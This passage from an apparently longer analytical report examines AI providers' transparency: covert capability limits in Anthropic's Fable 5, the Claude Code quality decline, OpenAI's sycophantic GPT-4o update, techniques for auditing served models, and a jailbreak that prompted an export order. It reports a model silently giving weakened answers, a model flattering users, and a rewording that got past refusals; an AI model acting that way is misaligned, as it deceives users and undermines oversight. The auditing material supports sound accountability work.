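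If many eligible Bedrock customers are not ready to store their own data by 31 December and Anthropic extends the exemption, that would suggest their objections still influence Anthropic. If the exemption lapses, those customers will face the choice they had in June, except that AWS will hold the data. Outsiders could learn more from a list of approved companies by size and industry. If it included small clinics and regional insurers as well as Wall Street banks, approval would seem to depend more on need than on bargaining power.

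## Two unannounced changes to Claude in 2026

Customers could read Fable 5's storage rule before they sent anything, but they could not see another restriction Anthropic placed on the model. If someone asked for help with certain kinds of AI development, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer without any notice. Three months earlier, the company's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse, and Anthropic took seven weeks to explain why. The restriction on Fable 5 was deliberate and Claude Code's decline came mostly from mistakes, but both gave customers weaker answers than they had reason to expect.

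### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed in a short passage of Fable 5's 319-page system card that it would limit Claude's effectiveness for requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the passage the next day. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement left them out, though it described the model's other new safeguards, which pass risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

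Anthropic listed three ways to weaken an answer. It could modify the prompt, so the model read something other than what the customer wrote. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of values. In each case, the customer's log would have shown an ordinary answer from Fable 5.

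Press accounts differ on what the limits did. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both reported that Fable 5 silently switched to a less capable model. The original passage rules this out, because Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". A customer can test Opus 4.8 to learn how good it is, but cannot do the same with a Fable 5 that Anthropic has weakened by an unknown amount.

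The accounts also differ on whom the limits affected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, first describes them as limits on AI research and later, more accurately, as limits on cutting-edge development work. The original passage and the revised version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) give the same three examples of what the safeguards target:

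- building pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare the data from which a model first learns
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many chips
- designing chips for AI

Anthropic's revised card adds that the safeguards should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. They were therefore not aimed at a hospital that trained a small program to read scans or an insurer that connected Fable 5 to its claims software. But Anthropic gave examples rather than a definition, so a start-up training a medium-sized language model could not have known whether the limits applied to it.

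### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main reason was safety. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. A technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the contractual ban on building competing models. After the criticism began, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

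In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its model openly but objected to the secrecy. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his field, and asked why Anthropic did not pass these requests to a weaker model, as it did with cybersecurity requests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

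Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, criticized Anthropic's safety reasoning as inconsistent. If the danger is AI that speeds up its own development, he argued, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard was not proposing this as a policy, since he does not want to slow AI development.

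The blogger thezvi is more sympathetic to Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks the company may legitimately refuse to help its rivals, and notes that every developer trains its models to hold back on some subjects without telling users. He still calls the hidden limits a serious mistake.

### Why Anthropic hid the limits, and what replaced them

Anthropic defended the aim of the limits but not the secrecy. On 10 June, the day after the launch, it told reporters that it would make the limits visible. It apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It published the revised system card on 11 June.

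Anthropic's developer account on X explained the original choice to hide the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a safeguard they can see. If someone rewords a forbidden request 20 times and Fable 5 announces each refusal, they learn which wordings get through. If it never announces a refusal, they get 20 plausible answers and cannot tell which ones are weak. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover more ground, so it catches more harmless requests. An invisible one can be narrow, but it also keeps honest customers from knowing which answers are weak.

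Fable 5's visible safeguards trigger far more often than the hidden limits. Anthropic said they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, compared with 0.03% of traffic for the hidden limits, although sessions and traffic are different units. The rate is much higher for some kinds of work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them.

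thezvi argues that a visible limit that triggers ten times as often would still do less damage, because every customer would know where they stood. Among 1,000 organisations, Anthropic's estimate implies that the hidden limits would have mainly affected about one. The other 999 could not have confirmed that they were unaffected, and any of them might have blamed the limits for an odd answer about machine learning.

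Under the new rule, Anthropic's chat apps pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Software that uses the API gets a refusal with a reason, or an answer from Opus 4.8 if the developer has chosen that option. The response shows which happened, so deployers can log it. Customers can also appeal a refusal they think is wrong, which they could not do when they did not know about the limit.

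Anthropic dropped the hidden limits in about a day but took 12 weeks to announce an alternative to its storage rule. The most likely reason is that it already had visible safeguards to copy, whereas customer-held storage needed a new system. The critics also had large audiences, and Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

Researchers who objected could have switched to another company's model, but how much performance they would have lost depended on their work. According to the system card, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, while Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. Anthropic therefore had a strong position with people doing the most difficult work, but very little advantage with the rest.

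### The decline of Claude Code

Claude Code reads a company's source code, edits it and runs commands. From early March 2026, users complained that it ignored instructions and made careless mistakes. In the title of an analysis she posted on GitHub on 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

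Her evidence came from records of her own use of the tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that she found the average number of files Claude read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. A programmer who changes an insurer's premium calculation without reading the files that use it is likely to break something. She also found that Claude began to rewrite whole files instead of making small changes. An automatic check for Claude stopping too early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month.

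The figures are weak evidence about other customers because they come from one user's work, with no comparison group. But her work stayed much the same throughout, so the fall is hard to attribute to a change of task.

### Anthropic's first answer

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April on GitHub and in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of her post. In February, Anthropic had stopped showing the model's reasoning in the tool. Cherny wrote that this changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned.

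Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Cherny also said Anthropic had lowered the tool's default "effort", which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, because users had complained that it used too many tokens. He said the tool had shown users a pop-up message about the change. Many users suspected that Anthropic was degrading its models to cope with demand, which a company spokesperson denied. According to Fortune (2026), some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several cancelled their subscriptions.

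Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in its products.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less reasoning, unless the user changed the setting |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to a paused session | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices |
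| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one test of quality |

The bug probably also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because the tool had to reprocess stored text instead of reusing it. All three changes affected the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, and the third also affected Opus 4.7.

None of the changes affected the API. An insurer whose claims software called Claude directly would have got the same service as before, even if the programmers who maintained that software with Claude Code got worse service. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build their own agents. Those companies could have passed the fault on to customers who had never heard of Claude Code.

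Anthropic's own checks had missed these problems. Many of its staff used versions of the tool that differed from the public one. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic's tests before it added the instruction to write less showed no decline. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of tests during the investigation.

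### What Laurenzo got right and wrong

The postmortem confirms Laurenzo's main finding. Willison concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, though the fault was in the tool and not the models. Laurenzo's dates also fit, since the failed checks began after 8 March, a few days after Anthropic had lowered the default effort. The bug was introduced only on 26 March, so most of the decline she recorded that month probably came from the lower setting. She had linked the decline to shallower reasoning, which a lower setting produces.

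Some of her other claims were wrong, or at least unproven. Her title blamed updates in February, but the earliest change that Anthropic identified dates from 4 March. She wrote that Claude itself had regressed, but the models had not changed. Cherny thought she had misread part of the data because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning, which made the mistake easy to make. Nothing in the postmortem contradicts him.

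Laurenzo saw Claude's behaviour begin to shift in late February, before any of the three changes. Earlier that month Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. Anthropic does not discuss this feature in the postmortem, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the shift.

Cherny was also only partly right. He was probably correct about the display, but on 6 April the bug was still deleting reasoning from sessions that had sat idle. Anthropic reversed the effort setting on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information while the problem was happening, not a detailed explanation weeks later.

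Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to the tool's standing instructions more widely, and to release risky changes gradually, but it did not promise to warn customers in advance. It also wrote in the April postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, in June, it launched Fable 5 with limits designed to make some of its answers worse. The April statement was about general quality, and the June limits applied to a narrow kind of request, but a customer who took the statement literally would have been misled.

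The small number of suppliers explains little of the decline itself. Programmers could switch to other tools, and some did. The decline came from decisions about speed and cost and from a coding error, all of which could happen at a company with many rivals.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI had a similar failure in 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had not announced the change, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users posted examples over the weekend, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the earlier version.

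OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had trusted its tests over people's impressions. But it began to reverse its change within three days, while Anthropic kept the lower effort setting for 34 days. Anyone could recognise flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot of it. Claude's decline showed up only as an average over many edits, so a programmer who watched it edit one file after reading two others would have seen nothing unusual.

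### How outsiders found out

Laurenzo's method could not have exposed Fable 5's hidden limits. She compared the tool with its past behaviour, but Fable 5 had its limits from the first day, so customers had no earlier answers to compare. Outsiders can also test statistically whether a model has changed, but such tests would struggle to detect a limit that applied only to rare requests. Anthropic's published passage made the correction possible. A similar passage could not have revealed the Claude Code bug, because Anthropic did not know about it.

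Someone also had to read the passage, and a reader quoted it in the Hacker News thread *System Card* within an hour of the card being posted there. The people affected were AI developers, who tend to read system cards on the day they come out. A hidden limit on advice about medical billing might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because few hospitals have anyone who would read 319 pages about a new model.

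Anthropic has since replaced the original passage in the card and noted the change in the changelog. A deployer that wants to know exactly which limits applied on 9 June has to rely on copies that readers made, which is a reason to save each system card on the day it appears.

Customers also have to start logging before a problem appears. Claude Code had saved Laurenzo's sessions as she worked, but Bedrock's log is off by default. A bank that keeps no prompts or answers, in order to protect its clients, would have no earlier answers to compare with this month's. It could instead run a fixed set of invented test letters every week and store the answers without exposing client information.

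Laurenzo's post also attracted public attention, drawing more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, and an answer from the head of the product. In the postmortem, Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults because users had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A small company with the same evidence could have used the same feedback command, though it might not have received a personal reply.

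## Checking from outside which model is being served

Programmers who thought Claude Code had become worse could compare it with its own earlier work. But an insurer that relies on a provider's published safety tests needs to know whether its letters go to the version that was tested, because the tests in a system card cover one version of a model with one set of filters and standing instructions. A good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows with a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will still behave safely after an update.

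### What the public documents connect

Another ICML paper from 2026, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviews the public documents of 13 companies. Seven develop models, and six are hosts, which run models on their own machines for customers. To connect a safety test to the model a customer is using, the documents would have to provide three things:

- the exact version that the company tested
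- an identifier in the API that shows which version is answering
- an account of which changes in behaviour lead the company to test again or to narrow its earlier safety claims

None of the 13 companies provides all three. The paper also reports four small experiments, in which behaviour varied with the type of response, the host (for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3), the language of the question and the date (over 30 days of repeated testing). Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the model, a filter or a hidden instruction caused the differences.

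A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, describes a similar puzzle, found by sending requests for the same model by two routes. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the prompt. No refusal on the other route cited it. The model may have invented the rule, or the company running it may have added the rule without telling anyone.

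*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts, scored the developers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes. Scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4. Most developers publish plenty about safety, and seven give numerical test results. But only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and only partly, because some of its figures on dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one described in the safety report.

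OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not state which of the dated versions sold through OpenAI's API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A hospital that tested the first release and used the tenth would have seen the same model name in its logs.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind it. The audit measures only disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company swapped its model. Some hosts publish more than the large developers do. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator who notes the hash can later request the same version, although the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

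Abraham and Bucknall also propose that a large change in a model's abilities or refusals should require a full new evaluation, and that a smaller measurable drift should require new documentation. The company would also have to disclose any change to a filter, a system prompt or the way it routes requests. They acknowledge that a company could still tune its model to do well on the reference tests while the model drifted in other ways.

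### Comparing a host with a reference copy

A customer who rents an open-weight model can check whether the host is really serving that model, because anyone can download a copy to compare. The host has a reason to cheat because it can cut its costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the check as a statistical test of whether answers from the host and from a trusted copy could have come from the same model.

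Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of paid requests this takes to 100. Their test has five steps:

1. The customer sends an ordinary question to the host once.
2. It puts the same question to its own copy 100 times.
3. It scores all 101 answers by how surprising their words are to its own copy. At each point the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used.
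4. It finds where the host's answer falls among the other 100. If the answer is more surprising than 70 of them, its position is 0.7.
5. It repeats this with 99 more questions.

If the host runs the same model, each position is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To measure how far the positions depart from an even spread, the customer sorts all *n* of them from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates

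ω² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]².

The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where position number *i* would lie in a perfectly even spread. With 100 questions, ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time by chance. If the host has substituted a weaker model whose positions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, ω² is 0.35 with four questions, which is too low to justify an accusation. With 100 questions it is about 8.3.

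Zhu and colleagues also considered a host that sends only some requests to the cheaper model. They averaged how often the test caught the host over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. A perfect test would score close to 1.

| What the host substituted | Llama (3 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | Gemma (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
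| 8-bit version | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules | Not tested | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

The test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a score of 0.05 is no better than guessing. This test and two others missed the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. An 8-bit copy probably answers much like the original, so missing one matters less to an insurer than missing a 4-bit copy. On live services, the test flagged Llama in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it did not reliably flag Gemma at Nebius.

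An alarm does not prove that the host cheated. A test that compares answers character by character flagged Mistral on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in every trial because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged 21% of trials. Hosts can also set off an alarm by adding their own system prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) found that the rank-based test wrongly flagged 53% of honest hosts that did this, and that the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly flagged 67%. An insurer might still find such an alarm useful, since it would want to know about a hidden instruction.

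*AgentProv* proposes a different test for AI agents. It gives an agent tasks and counts how often the agent chooses each available tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Extra instructions affect these choices less than they affect the wording of answers. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried, but wrongly reported one for 7% of the hosts that had added instructions.

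Keeping a reference copy can be expensive. Zhu and colleagues ran their small models on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would need more than 40 such cards.

### Watching for changes over time

A customer without a reference copy can still compare a model's current outputs with its earlier ones. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these figures. The figures vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because requests from different customers share the same machines, so the test compares the average over ten earlier replies with the average over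 ten from today.

Suppose the candidate "The" averaged −1.2 before and −1.5 now, and "I" averaged −2.0 before and −1.8 now. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, and the test statistic is their average, 0.25. To find out whether 0.25 is large, the customer randomly splits the 20 replies into two groups of ten and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits give a statistic of 0.25 or more, the model has probably changed.

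Running this check every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text comparison from *Model Equality Testing*. On small open-weight models, the check detected the change from one training step on a single example. It was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning that Anthropic had listed as a way to weaken Fable 5's answers.

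Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody confirmed what the changes were. When the researchers asked about some of them, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Most customers cannot use this test, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires. Providers can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens per answer from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

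A newer test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It sets the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most likely token and usually starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied for most likely, and either may appear. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one appears.

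The customer finds five such prompts and sends each one 50 times to set a baseline. After that, each check takes 15 requests, three for each prompt. If a tie still holds, all three answers will by chance start with the same word a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). If all five ties hold, this will happen on every prompt only about once in 1,000 checks (¼⁵).

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. In one of them, the host Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one, which its changelog confirms. Checking an endpoint every hour would have cost about $0.52 a year.

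The test failed on two OpenAI open-weight models hosted on Bedrock, because Bedrock hid their reasoning, so the first token never appeared. Fable 5.2's hidden reasoning and fixed temperature would block the test too. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a method that needs only summaries of the reasoning. A different model writes these summaries for Claude, so an alarm could mean that Anthropic had changed either Claude or the model that summarizes its reasoning.

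Both kinds of monitoring can detect that something has changed, but not what. New graphics cards at the data centre can set off an alarm, while shortening long answers at busy times might not, because the first token could stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their test as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer look, which for an insurer would mean rerunning its own set of past letters.

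### What the tests miss

In 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared the available methods and called the software-only ones "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on the text of answers needed many queries and failed to detect subtle substitutions. Tests on probabilities failed because the probabilities vary between requests.

The missed 8-bit models support the first criticism. The second now looks overstated when the aim is to detect change, because averaging deals with much of the variation, but it still applies when a customer wants to know which model it is using. A dishonest provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and send it to the genuine model. The rank-based test uses ordinary questions to avoid this, but nobody has tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

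Changes that rarely take effect are even harder to detect. Based on Anthropic's estimate of how often Fable 5's hidden limits applied, 100 ordinary questions would have had about a 3% chance of triggering them at least once.

Some contracts also discourage this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either forbid benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which scored among the highest for disclosure, forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking. An insurer that checks its own claims software is unlikely to be sued, but a research group that publishes comparisons is at greater risk. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect such tests when researchers do them in good faith and explain their methods.

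### When the developer is the only source

What a customer can establish depends on who else has the model.

| What the customer rents | Possible reference | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from a host | Its own downloaded copy | Whether the host runs that model, apart from subtle changes |
| Closed model through a cloud platform or reseller | The developer's own API | Whether the two services behave alike |
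| Closed model from its developer | None | Whether the model has changed since the customer's first test |

A company that rents Llama can test several hosts and leave any that fails. A company that uses Claude could compare Amazon's Bedrock with Anthropic's API and might catch a fault at Amazon. But if Anthropic changed the model on both at once, the two would still match. *AgentProv* acknowledges that its test cannot be used on a closed model when the customer has no trusted source to compare it with.

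Secrecy causes this problem more directly than the small number of suppliers does, since 20 closed models would be no easier to check than one. But having few suppliers limits what a customer can do about it. A bank that insists on a model it can verify has to use an open-weight one, and if none of those is good enough, it must either trust a closed developer or do without. Developers of closed models therefore have little reason to make their models checkable unless a rival does so first.

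### Proof from the hardware

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* recommends trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When a model loads, the hardware calculates a hash of the model and the software that runs it, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The paper found that this process, called attestation, slows the model only modestly.

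Some companies already sell this. Verma and Drean (2026) write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that their company, Tinfoil, runs every model inside such an enclave. For an open-weight model, the customer can calculate the expected hash from the public files. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish the hash of the version it tested, which it could do without revealing the model. A bank could then confirm that the model processing its customers' complaints was the one described in the safety report.

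Attestation also requires trust in the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A customer that relies on it shifts some of its trust from the model's developer to Nvidia, which also has few rivals.

The proof covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so a filter or routing system elsewhere could still change the answers. It also shows which model is running, but not how that model behaves. If Anthropic had tested and attested Fable 5 with its hidden limits in place, the hash would still have matched.

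### Evaluators inside the companies

The other substitute for a customer's own check is an independent evaluator with access inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

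OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this kind of access can learn things that no customer's test would reveal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives an idea of what evaluators need. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code should give outside evaluators the model's chains of thought, its internal calculations, its system prompt and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator inside Anthropic might be able to check whether the version in a system card matches the one answering customers,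 and publish the result. The public documents don't show this, and the check would, at least for the day it was done.

Whether anyone makes that comparison depends on the evaluators' priorities and, at OpenAI, on the agreed scope. Deployers are not parties to these arrangements and cannot ask for a particular check. A report may also reach them too late. Suppose a filter added in February makes a model refuse ordinary questions about medicines, and an assessor discovers this in March. If OpenAI asks for a two-month delay and the assessor agrees, a hospital that uses the model will read about it in May.

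Redactions create a similar difficulty. Both companies have legitimate secrets, but when a passage is missing, a deployer cannot tell whether that passage concerned the model it rents unless the evaluator is free to describe what kind of information the company removed.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to compare how they handle changes to their models, which no customer can do. This arrangement also means that deployers depend on very few evaluators as well as few suppliers. METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner, because examiners work for public authorities that can demand records and punish a bank for withholding them, while METR has only the access that the two companies have agreed to give it.

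## Losing access: Windsurf in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Tests and outside evaluators cannot help a company that has lost access to its model. This has happened to Anthropic's customers at very short notice at least twice. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. In June 2026, it switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone after an order from the US government.

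### Windsurf

Windsurf's tool let programmers choose among models from several developers, and the company recommended Claude. In early June 2025, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the announcement, which its later owner, Cognition, now has on its website as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, put the notice at less than five days, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*.

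Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. But nobody had confirmed the takeover (van Klinken, 2025, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*), so Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

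Limited capacity and rivalry may both have been reasons. Windsurf offered to pay for the full capacity, but a chip that serves Windsurf cannot serve another customer at the same time. Rivalry probably mattered more, since Kaplan gave the takeover reports as the main reason and Windsurf's tool competed with Claude Code. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's bid had collapsed a few days earlier, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed to buy Windsurf.

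In the meantime, Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but could not get enough on such short notice. It stopped offering the Claude 3 models to people on free plans and trials, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make it a more attractive substitute. Users without direct access could still use Claude by supplying their own key, which meant opening and paying for a separate Anthropic account. A small firm trying out Windsurf would therefore have needed a second contract to use Claude, because of a dispute it had no say in.

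### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, anywhere in the world. Access by foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, also counted as an export.

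Anthropic can see which account and key a request comes from, but not the nationality of the person who made it. A hospital's software, for example, may send every request under one key, whoever typed it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

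| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government vetting of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June | The order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm in Washington, and it disables both models |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
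| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow |

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the concern was about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, reports that the model refused to "review this code for security issues" but accepted "fix this code", and that the method still took several manual steps.

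When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could get similar help from other models. The government did not publish its own evidence. The Commerce undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reports. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

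Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells Fable 5 through Bedrock, and its researchers wrote the report that prompted the order. With so few large companies in the market, one firm can invest in a model's developer, resell the model and criticize it at the same time. Bedrock customers had no way to learn what Amazon knew about the model.

Officials blame Anthropic for the order. An unnamed White House official called it "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein criticises the letter as "standardless" and based on contested facts. A deployer could not tell which account was right. A software company would have needed to know the jailbreak technique to check whether its own users had tried it, and Anthropic described it only in outline.

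Anthropic got the order lifted partly by making promises. It agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give them early access to its most capable models, but it made no matching promise to warn customers.

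Anthropic also changed the model slightly before it came back, adding a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. A company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to repeat at least the programming tests in July.

### How much harm the withdrawal did

The best evidence comes from programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that projects accepted within seven days.

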